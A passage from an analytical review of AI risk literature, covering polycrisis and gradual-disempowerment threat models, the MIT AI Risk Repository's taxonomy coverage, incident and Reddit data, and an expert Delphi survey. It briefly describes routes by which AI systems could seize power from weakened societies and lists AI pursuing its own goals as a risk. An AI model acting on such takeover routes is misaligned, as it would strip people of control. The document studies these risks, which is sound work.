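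The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it directs attention to the connections that need monitoring. But she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which early warnings would show that a society was near one. Until someone answers those questions, it is hard to say what observation would refute her.

### The polycrisis model

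Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument with fewer assumptions about how societies work. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, states it in three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and greater inequality.
2. These harms will interact, so that the total is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone.
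3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, that the factors together cause much more harm than the sum of the harms each would cause in isolation.

Harms that are manageable separately can become unmanageable together when they compete for the same limited response. Suppose a government can contain ten serious incidents a year. AI-enabled cyberattacks cause eight, and failures of AI systems in hospitals and power stations cause another eight. The government could contain either kind alone, but it can't contain all sixteen incidents, so six do their full damage.

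Bales describes four ways in which AI harms could weaken a society's response to other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality create unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated crises use up money, staff and public patience.
- Wealthy people can protect themselves from the damage, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

He sees three routes from there to existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control, people could hand so many decisions to AI that no one is in charge, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them.

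Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to investigate. The model describes how AI harms could combine into a disaster, but does not estimate how likely this is. He deliberately concentrates on cases that go badly, and acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage.

### Gradual disempowerment

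Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry less about damage than about dependence. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence.
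4. AI may also pursue harmful incentives that already exist, such as profit at the public's expense, more effectively than people do.
5. A system that stops serving people can push the others in the same direction, for instance when companies use their wealth to shape policy.
6. Therefore people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them, perhaps even the ability to meet basic needs.

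The main historical evidence concerns "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they have less need to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.

They also explain why an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, could backfire. It would solve the immediate problem of poverty but create a political problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their work.

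Norway complicates the analogy. It has a large oil income but remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests voting and courts can protect people even when a state has other sources of money. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs human officials, soldiers and workers, and that nobody has yet seen a state that doesn't.

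Gradual disempowerment also differs from the other two models in that its milder form would not need to injure anyone at any step. People might grow richer, crime might fall and public services might improve while human influence declined. An incident database would have nothing to record, and a severity scale based on deaths, money and breaches of privacy could show no harm until it was too late to reverse the decline.

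### Which links have evidence

All three arguments depend on one kind of harm making another worse. Some of these links have good precedents, mostly from before modern AI.

| Link | Evidence | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate automated systems combine to cause a crash | The 2010 flash crash, cited by Critch and Russell | People reversed the damage |
| Inequality leads to unrest and a weaker state | Historical studies by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, cited by Bales | The accounts differ in many details, and AI did not cause the inequality |
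| One crisis leaves less capacity for others | COVID-19 left Britain's health service with little spare capacity at its peaks, as Bales notes | The crisis was temporary |
| States that need citizens less respond to them less | Rentier states, cited by Kulveit and colleagues | Some oil-rich states remain democratic |
| Corporate wealth changes policy and culture | The tobacco industry's long campaign, cited by Kulveit and colleagues | Many governments did eventually regulate tobacco |
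| Disinformation changes election results | Bales judges that campaigns have plausibly had little effect so far | More persuasive AI could change this |

There is fairly good evidence that harms can worsen one another, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without limit. Several of these precedents ended in at least partial recovery, and none shows the whole sequence from ordinary harms to an irreversible collapse.

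Evidence against the polycrisis model is easier to specify than evidence against the others. If countries with several serious AI harms suffered no more than the sum of what each harm does elsewhere, that would count against the second claim. Evidence against gradual disempowerment would be a state or economy that needed far less human work but remained accountable to its people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measurements, including AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they have no threshold at which human influence would become critically low, and they leave finding one to future research.

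By their own figures, labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60% for more than a century when they wrote, so any such process was still at an early stage. This doesn't refute a prediction about AI that can do most human work, but a large and lasting fall in that share would support it much more strongly than the analogy with oil does.

### Whether societies adapt faster than harms accumulate

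A simple model illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that each year AI adds 10 units of damage to a society, and the society repairs a quarter of its existing damage. The damage levels off at 40 units (10 ÷ 0.25), where yearly repairs equal new damage. A steady flow of harm is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

The outcome changes if damage affects the rate of repair. If damage weakens courts, hospitals and public trust until the society repairs only a tenth of it each year, the total rises towards 100 units. If repair stops, the damage grows without limit. But if people respond to growing damage by repairing half of it each year, the total falls to 20 units. Kasirzadeh and Bales think that AI harms could lower the rate of repair, while their critics expect people to respond by raising it.

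In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most direct criticism, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, in part to demand rules on the use of AI.

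He also objects to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of social protection, China's government controls deployment tightly, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Outcomes would probably differ by country, which makes a simultaneous worldwide decline less likely.

Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a larger place in these scenarios, but he overstates its absence. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, and her diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that anyone who held back would lose to competitors who didn't. They add that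 a state that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may likewise fall behind one that doesn't.

Jedlička's historical examples don't settle the matter either, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe. He expects serious conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, possibly before very advanced AI arrives. That would be a different, and perhaps faster, route to disaster than those in the gradual scenarios.

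In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The reviewers want researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society now.

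They searched the literature in September 2024, before Bales and Kulveit's team published their papers. The criticism applies only partly to those newer papers, which are largely about institutions and economic power. The complaint about tipping points still applies, because nobody has yet located one.

Nobody has measured how fast societies adapt to AI harms overall, or how fast the harms build up. The speed of adaptation probably depends on the harm. Screenwriters knew what threatened them and had a union that could strike, but people who each lose a little to inaccurate answers have no union and may not know they have lost anything, so they may see no reason to respond. Resistance is likely to be weakest against small, scattered harms that nobody is responsible for addressing.

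### What follows for ownership

If the argument holds, bodies that exist to prevent catastrophes have a reason to care about much smaller harms, and assigning each harm to a separate agency would not be enough. A labour ministry might manage unemployment competently and a cyber agency might handle most attacks, without either noticing that unemployment and cyberattacks together were exhausting the government. Kasirzadeh calls a version of this the "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate ways of defining AI risk leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed.

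She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor a sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they watch for threats to the whole financial system. The network would operate alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. It could detect a combined harm that a single regulator would miss, but to take responsibility for that harm, some member would also need the power to make companies or ministries act.

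Kulveit and colleagues argue that rules limiting AI's influence would sacrifice some of its economic value, which would give companies a reason to evade them and governments a reason not to adopt them. They therefore expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If they are right, a national regulator could be responsible for preventing it and still lack the means to do so.

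If the argument fails, catastrophe researchers would have little reason to study the individual harms. But someone still has to be responsible for a harm that kills thousands of people or costs billions of dollars, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation. Ordinary regulators would have to take it on and weigh it against the benefits of the same AI systems.

The evidence so far best supports a position between these two, in which harms worsen one another but societies usually recover. Governments would then still need someone to watch for combined effects, but they could start with modest powers and correct their mistakes, which would be unsafe if the first serious failure might be permanent.

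## What the taxonomies cover when laid side by side

Taxonomies often use one word for different harms, or different words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a chatbot repeating a patient's medical records or to a government watching its citizens. Comparing taxonomies therefore requires translating them into common categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) does this for 74 published documents. The resulting MIT AI Risk Repository has 24 subdomains and records which documents cover each one.

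### Building the repository

The team worked in five steps:

1. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English texts that combined terms for AI, for risk, and for a framework, taxonomy or review. After following up references and asking experts, they had 17,288 records.
2. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the likeliest matches first. They stopped when relevant records stopped appearing, after 7,945, and left the other 9,343 unread. They then assessed 91 full texts and kept 43.
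3. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31.
4. The team copied out each document's categories and subcategories of risk in the original wording, which gave 1,725 entries.
5. They sorted the entries into the taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022, and changed its categories wherever entries did not fit. They ended with seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, and could place 1,506 of the entries (87%).

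Experts had also suggested nine of the first 43 documents, so 40 of the 74 came from recommendations. The recommendations probably made the collection more complete, since a keyword search would miss many company and government reports, but they also made its contents depend on whom the team knew.

One researcher used judgement to sort each entry, consulting the others where necessary, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. The categories also favour the scheme by Weidinger and colleagues, which was the starting point.

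The team excluded entries that were too vague, and gave "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example of a description too broad to code. This rule probably removed more systemic harms than individual ones, because a weakened parliament is much harder to describe precisely than a leaked medical record.

### Overlap between five taxonomies

A simple way to compare two taxonomies is to divide the number of domains both cover by the number at least one covers. Shelby and colleagues cover six of the seven domains, all except AI system safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cover three: malicious use, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety. They share two domains and together cover all seven, so the overlap is 2 of 7, or 29%.

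The table below repeats the calculation for every pair among five taxonomies, using the coverage Slattery and colleagues recorded. The only unfamiliar one, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, lists capabilities, such as deception and hacking, that could make an AI system extremely dangerous.

| Pair | Domains in common | Subdomains in common |
|---|---|---|
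| Shelby, Weidinger (2022) | 6 of 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Shelby, Hendrycks | 2 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| Shelby, Critch and Russell | 2 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| Shelby, Shevlane | 1 of 7 | 0 of 12 |
| Weidinger (2022), Hendrycks | 2 of 7 | 3 of 16 |
| Weidinger (2022), Critch and Russell | 2 of 7 | 1 of 16 |
| Weidinger (2022), Shevlane | 1 of 7 | 1 of 14 |
| Hendrycks, Critch and Russell | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 |
| Hendrycks, Shevlane | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
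| Critch and Russell, Shevlane | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The taxonomies agree much less on subdomains than on broad domains. Shelby and Hendrycks both cover malicious use, but Shelby lists fraud, while Hendrycks lists weapons and cyberattacks. Under socioeconomic and environmental harm, Shelby covers damage to the environment, while Hendrycks covers competition between developers and failures of governance. The only subdomains they share are disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

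Even a shared subdomain can contain different harms. To describe the concentration of power, Slattery and colleagues cite Shelby on how AI may entrench existing inequalities in who can use and benefit from it, and Hendrycks on how it may help governments censor and oppress people. An elderly man who can't use his bank's chatbot and a dissident under constant surveillance would therefore both come under the same heading.

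Hendrycks and Shevlane both write about catastrophic risks, but their lists have an overlap of only 1 in 7, the same proportion as Hendrycks and Shelby. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that fairness and catastrophe researchers study different things, partly because it can result from one list being short. Shevlane's list covers two subdomains and Hendrycks's covers six, so their overlap could never exceed 2 of 6.

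The five taxonomies together cover 19 of the 24 subdomains. They miss attacks on AI systems, lack of transparency, AI welfare, the loss of "consensus reality" (a shared understanding of what is true), and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

Some of these absences are misleading. Critch and Russell's paper discusses the trading algorithms behind the 2010 flash crash, but Slattery's team recorded no multi-agent risk for it. The team also recorded no job losses for Shelby and colleagues, whose "macro socio-economic harms" include unemployment. This is probably because each entry could go into only one subdomain, so a broad entry that mentions several harms counts towards only one of them and the others seem to be missing.

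### Coverage across the whole collection

No document covers all 24 subdomains. The median is eight, and the taxonomy by Gipiškis and colleagues covers the most, with 20. The next table gives the percentage of documents that mention each domain and subdomain. The third column is the average of the subdomain figures.

| Domain | At least one subdomain | Average subdomain | Each subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
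| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 37% | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance between groups 16% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 45% | Loss of privacy 56%; attacks on AI systems 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 27% | False or misleading information 37%; loss of consensus reality 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 49% | Weapons and cyberattacks 60%; disinformation and surveillance 51%; fraud and manipulation 37% |
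| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 34% | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 34% | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; concentration of power 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 29% | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare 3% |

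Of the 74 documents, 77% cover the socioeconomic domain, but a document counts towards that figure if it mentions any one of six subdomains. One covers environmental harm and nothing else. Critch and Russell cover only competitive dynamics and governance failure within the domain. Both documents count in full, although neither has an entry for lost jobs. Fewer than half of the 74 deal with unemployment and inequality.

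Domains with more subdomains have more chances to be counted as covered. Malicious use has only three but still reaches 73% coverage, because its average subdomain appears in almost half the documents, compared with about a third for the average socioeconomic subdomain. AI system safety has the highest coverage of any domain, but its subdomain average is one of the lowest because two of its six subdomains appear in hardly any documents.

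Slattery and colleagues hope their review will reduce duplicated work, and they give new taxonomies of socioeconomic and environmental harms as an example. That advice seems premature, because a taxonomy that explained how competition between developers injures people would be fairly unusual, even if another list that mentioned inequality in general terms would add little.

Coverage doesn't measure depth, because a single line counts as much as a chapter. Competitive dynamics appears in 21% of documents but accounts for about 1% of the risks in the database, so most documents that include it treat it briefly. Multi-agent risks appear in a third as many documents but account for about 3% of the risks. Neither figure measures how much work goes into preventing a harm. A company could employ a hundred people to prevent a harm that few taxonomies mention, or copy a long list of harms into a policy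 document and do nothing about them.

### Harms without a clear culprit

Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause. They recorded whether each description attributed the risk to a human decision, an AI system or something else, and whether the outcome was intended. "Something else" includes interactions between people and AI, and descriptions too ambiguous to classify.

For fraud and manipulation, 81% of the entries attribute the harm to people and 82% describe it as intentional. The entries on unfair discrimination are also fairly consistent, with 71% attributing the harm to the AI system and 78% describing it as unintentional.

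There is much less agreement about slower, wider harms. For the loss of human agency, half the entries fall under "something else". Of the roughly 20 entries on the loss of consensus reality, 23% attribute it to people, 36% to AI and 41% to neither, while 59% don't make clear whether anyone intends it. With so few entries, the exact percentages mean little. Still, a regulator could start work on fraud with the existing descriptions, because they identify someone to stop, but would have to work out who was doing what before it could start on the loss of consensus reality.

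### Omissions and late arrivals

The team wanted broad classifications, so they excluded papers about only one kind of risk, one sector or one location. As a result, a harm could have a large specialist literature and still look neglected. The papers by Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues on gradual routes to catastrophe are not among the 74. A list of AI risks in finance wouldn't qualify either, although it would naturally include interacting trading algorithms.

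*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, is an exception to the rule, because it is in the collection but covers only the multi-agent risks subdomain. Only five documents mention these risks, so excluding it would have left four.

The team also read only English-language sources. The collection includes papers from Tsinghua and Peking universities, but it leaves out lists published only in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic. Harms that matter most where people use AI in other languages may therefore be underrepresented.

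A subject can also score low because it is new. Grouping the 72 documents with usable entries by date helps distinguish new subjects from neglected ones.

| Year of document | Documents | Mention multi-agent risks | Mention loss of consensus reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 41 | 0 | 7 (17%) |
| 2024 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |
| 2025 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 2 (18%) |

The share of documents that mention multi-agent risks rose from zero to more than a quarter in about two years. The overall share is only 7%, mostly because many of the documents were published before companies began deploying AI agents widely.

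By contrast, researchers have listed the loss of consensus reality since at least 2021, and its share has hardly moved, whereas a new subject's share would be growing. Low coverage is therefore more likely to indicate neglect here than elsewhere in the repository, although the numbers are so small that one or two more documents would change the percentages noticeably.

### Model cards and recorded incidents

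Taxonomies list what researchers think might go wrong. With the comparison by Rao and colleagues, readers can check the taxonomies, domain by domain, against developers' warnings and recorded incidents.

For the developers' view, they used model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site had 461,181 model cards in July 2024, but only 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest and sorted them into the repository's seven domains.

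The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and run to January 2025. Contributors submit them, mostly from press coverage, and volunteer editors review them. The table compares Rao's results with the 2026 version of the repository.

| Domain | Risks in taxonomies | Risks in model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 44% | 27% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 3% | 8% |
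| Misinformation | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | Under 2% | 4% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 37% | 24% |

The figures in each column add up to roughly 100%, so a domain's share can fall simply because another has grown. The columns also count different things. An entry in a taxonomy may describe a harm to millions of people, while an incident may involve one person. Many mentions in model cards are copies, because developers who adapt a popular model often reuse its documentation.

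Even so, some of the differences are large. Discrimination accounts for 44% of the risks in model cards, partly because most models on Hugging Face process language and developers know that such models reproduce prejudice. Developers can also test for prejudice before release, but they have little idea whether a model will eventually contribute to unemployment and probably wouldn't consider that a limitation of the model.

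Fraud is the clearest case of a harm that researchers underrate, accounting for 15% of incidents but only 5% of the risks in taxonomies. Disinformation and surveillance make up another 7% of incidents. Cyberattacks and weapons, a subdomain that 60% of taxonomies cover, account for almost none.

It is still reasonable for researchers to cover weapons. They list catastrophes to prevent the first one, and the recorded incidents end in January 2025, before AI agents that could act on people's computers were common. But researchers don't need to forecast fraud, because it was already happening, often to people who could describe exactly what they had lost.

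Socioeconomic harm makes up a small share of incidents, as expected of any slow harm. Rao and colleagues describe researchers' attention to it as forward-looking. A factory that replaces 200 workers overnight would probably make the news, but the loss of the same number of jobs would not if 200 firms each left a departing clerk's position unfilled.

### Reports from Reddit

People who use AI describe yet another set of problems. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google, examined 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of posts about AI harms.

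A language model picked out 575,000 posts that described a harm or a worry about one. It then listed the concerns in each post, merged similar ones and arranged the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy, so the categories came from the posts.

When two researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, only 70% were about AI harms. If that rate holds throughout, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harms. The researchers had designed the filter to let in doubtful posts so that it would miss few relevant ones. The later sorting was more accurate, with 89% of the category labels correct in a small sample.

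The biggest category, at 45% of posts, was user frustration, which includes slow responses, paywalls and odd formatting. Most of this would be trivial on any severity scale.

Rowe and colleagues then compared their categories with the repository's and judged that their own covered 13 of its 24 subdomains fully and eight partly. They had no category for environmental harm, the concentration of power, or AI welfare. The first two each appear in about 40% of taxonomies. People on Reddit sometimes mention them, but too rarely for the method to give them a category. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and people don't experience the concentration of power the way they experience a wrongly suspended account.

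Unfair discrimination appears in more taxonomies than any other subdomain, but the corresponding Reddit category had only 5,546 posts, or 1%. Another 34,023 posts were complaints about the algorithms that manage delivery drivers, data labellers and other gig workers. One driver accepted an order at 2.45pm, but the app gave him a collection deadline of 2.43pm and then marked him down for being late.

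Reddit posts are a poor basis for concluding that discrimination matters less than late deliveries, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, and many of the people most exposed to discrimination are missing. Drivers also have forums where comparing their pay helps them spot a pattern, while someone turned down for a loan by a biased model usually sees only the refusal.

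The same problem affects job applicants. One person spent nearly an hour recording answers to an automated interview and was rejected within five minutes, which is fairly good evidence that no human had watched the recording. But an applicant can't tell from a fast rejection that four other employers use the same model. The 5,380 posts about automated hiring show that applicants resent it, but they provide little evidence of how often the same people are rejected everywhere.

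The repository's subdomain on overreliance includes emotional dependence, but no subdomain mentions what happens when a company removes an AI that people depend on. About 8,500 Reddit posts described grief after a company withdrew or changed an AI companion. The number of these posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good.

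Workers also posted complaints that managers had ordered them to use AI tools without understanding what the tools could do, then left staff to correct the output. One instance might take up an afternoon, but the lost time across an economy could be considerable. Rowe and colleagues did not try to estimate it, and employees' posts don't measure lost productivity.

The method's main advantage is speed. The researchers could see a surge in complaints within days, whereas the repository's team reviews new documents twice a year. The computing for the whole analysis cost $3,515. However, the method can't find harms that victims haven't noticed. People complained in more than 28,000 posts that AI had invented facts, but a reader who believed a false search summary and never found out would not have complained.

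These three records are poor guides to slow harms that affect a whole society, because developers write about their own models, journalists write about events, and most Reddit users write about themselves. Of the four sources, only the academic taxonomies devote much space to such harms, so the other three can't show whether researchers have the balance right.

### AI welfare as a boundary case

AI welfare gets the least coverage of any harm in the taxonomies, though low coverage alone doesn't show that a harm falls between ethics and catastrophe research. Only two of the 74 documents mention it, one from 2016 and one from 2025, and it accounts for less than 1% of the risks. An AI system might become able to feel pleasure and pain, and people might then mistreat it, deliberately or because they didn't realise it could feel. Slattery and colleagues think this deserves attention until researchers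 can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems.

That is a reasonable argument for studying harm to AI systems, but it doesn't make the harm mid-severity. Most definitions of AI harm cover people, groups, institutions and the environment, so somebody would first have to decide that an AI system can be a victim. The harm is zero if these systems feel nothing, but it could be enormous if they can suffer and companies run millions of copies. Neither outcome is moderate, even though multiplying a small probability of suffering by an enormous harm might give a moderate expected value.

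AI welfare isn't necessarily systemic either. A company that tormented one sentient system in a laboratory would be wronging that system, whatever other companies did and even if no harm had built up across society. Multi-agent risks get almost as little coverage but are much more clearly systemic. They require at least two systems to interact, and when hundreds of trading programs interact, a whole market can suffer losses even though each program works as its owner intended.

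## How severe experts judge each harm and whom they hold responsible

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how bad the harms in each of the repository's 24 subdomains are and who should prevent them. We can't infer either from the number of taxonomies that mention a harm. On average, the experts rated most of these risks as middling in severity, but they also gave them a sizeable chance of causing a catastrophe. They largely agreed on which groups are most exposed and which should take the lead, but much less on how exposed or responsible the other groups are.

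### Three rounds and two scenarios

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same survey several times and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The panelists first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and again in November, after seeing charts of everyone's ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The researchers recruited experts from a database of authors and conference attendees, through participants' recommendations and professional networks, and through a self-nomination form. To qualify, an expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research. The researchers could track the response rate only for the database and the recommendations, where 163 of 826 invited people (20%) completed the survey. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe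 or North America. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine members worked at leading AI companies.

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They judged each risk's severity under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues kept these descriptions short because naming a specific budget might have anchored the answers, but they acknowledge that different experts probably imagined different policies.

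### Middling averages and a chance of catastrophe

With the severity levels numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), these five risks had the highest average under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
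| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The five averages are almost identical, about halfway between "substantial" and "severe". Median scores across all 24 risks cluster around "substantial", yet the panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

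Both results can be true because an average doesn't show how widely each expert spread their 100 points. Suppose an expert puts 5 points on negligible, 20 on minor, 40 on substantial, 25 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. The average is 3.15, close to "substantial", although the expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance.

The average also counts every step up the scale as the same size, but the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold with each step. If the same expert was thinking about money, and each loss was the minimum for its level, the expected loss would be about $10 billion, almost all of it from the 10% chance of catastrophe.

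The label "mid-severity" works better for a specific harm, such as the hours that staff lose correcting bad AI output, than for a whole subdomain. False information is mid-severity by the experts' average level, but so are weapons and cyberattacks. If risks are judged by expected loss in dollars, a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is enough to reach the upper limit of "severe", so as many as 18 of the 24 risks could be at or above that limit. Even a specific harm with this label could turn out much worse.

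False information has nearly as high an average as weapons and cyberattacks despite a much lower chance of catastrophe, so the rest of its points must sit higher on the scale. Without the points for catastrophe, its average is 3.21, the highest of the five risks, compared with 3.09 for weapons and cyberattacks. The gap is small, and the groups of experts who rated each risk only partly overlapped, but they evidently didn't consider false information a minor harm.

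### What counts as a catastrophe

A 20% chance of catastrophe here covers any of several outcomes, including more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, notes that experts had to use the highest applicable level when several types of harm were possible. A data breach that exposed a million people's records ("substantial") and cost $200 million ("severe") would therefore count as severe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of "mass harm that could kill millions".

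The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. Setting $100 billion equal to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, a small fraction of the figure US regulators use when weighing the cost of a safety rule.

The survey question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" within five years, without specifying whether it had to come from a single event. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the damage would be "catastrophic" even if society was flourishing. Another wrote that AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". The scale has no such threshold, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, and the same figure appears in comments on cyberattacks and false information. At least some experts therefore seem to have added up losses over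 the whole period.

That ambiguity matters a great deal for harms that build up slowly. An average loss of $50 for each of the 2 billion people who see Google's AI Overviews would total $100 billion. Two experts who both expected this outcome could still disagree about its severity. One who added up the losses would call it a catastrophe, while one who was picturing a single disaster might give it a low rating.

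The probabilities also cannot be combined into one figure, because the risks are not independent and the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% only if the risks were independent. An AI-assisted attack on power grids could count under weapons and cyberattacks, under dangerous capabilities, and under competitive dynamics if a company had rushed the model to market. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Its high rating therefore partly reflects the harms it might lead to.

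### Risks that persist after mitigation

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The experts put both dangerous capabilities and the weapons and cyberattacks subdomain at 12%. The other three belong to the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain: the concentration of power and inequality and unemployment, at 11% each, and environmental harm, at 12%. Every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

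The largest falls were mostly among risks that had started high, so Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or whether the risks simply had more room to fall. The starting level doesn't seem to explain everything, though. Competitive dynamics and the concentration of power started at similar levels, 17% and 18%, but competitive dynamics fell to 7% and the concentration of power only to 11%.

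Some reasons appear in the experts' comments. One expert thought developers could ease the race fairly cheaply by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. Another noted that pragmatic mitigations target safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly. Saeri and colleagues likewise conclude that safeguards built into a model can't solve problems caused by market structure, and that these problems are a matter for competition policy and labour protection.

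The result for environmental harm deserves more caution. The estimate fell from 17% to 12%, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, but only 34 experts rated this risk, the fewest for any. One of them described environmental damage as already severe without AI. If others were also thinking of climate change as a whole, a cost-effective effort by AI companies would make little difference to their ratings.

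### Where concern and severity part

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. If each expert had chosen three at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and then the loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

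More than a fifth of the panel put loss of consensus reality in their top three, though it is not among the five most severe risks and only 16% of taxonomies mention it. The gap is wider for overreliance on AI, which ranks eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity, while anyone could name it as a concern. Outsiders may have been reacting to prominent news stories about chatbots, in which case the specialists' lower rating is the better guide.

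The scale itself may also be responsible. Its ten areas of harm include property, privacy and democratic norms, but not lost skills, weaker judgement or emotional dependence, so overreliance can score highly only if it leads to harm in one of the ten areas. One expert gave the example of lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented, which could cost $10,000 each time. Another worried about a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment", which the scale doesn't measure, and thought it would become very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI.

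Both explanations are plausible, and the study can't distinguish between them. The difference in rank may also exaggerate the disagreement. The first and fifth risks by severity are only 0.05 points apart, so a very small difference in score could move a risk down several places.

### Who is exposed and who should act

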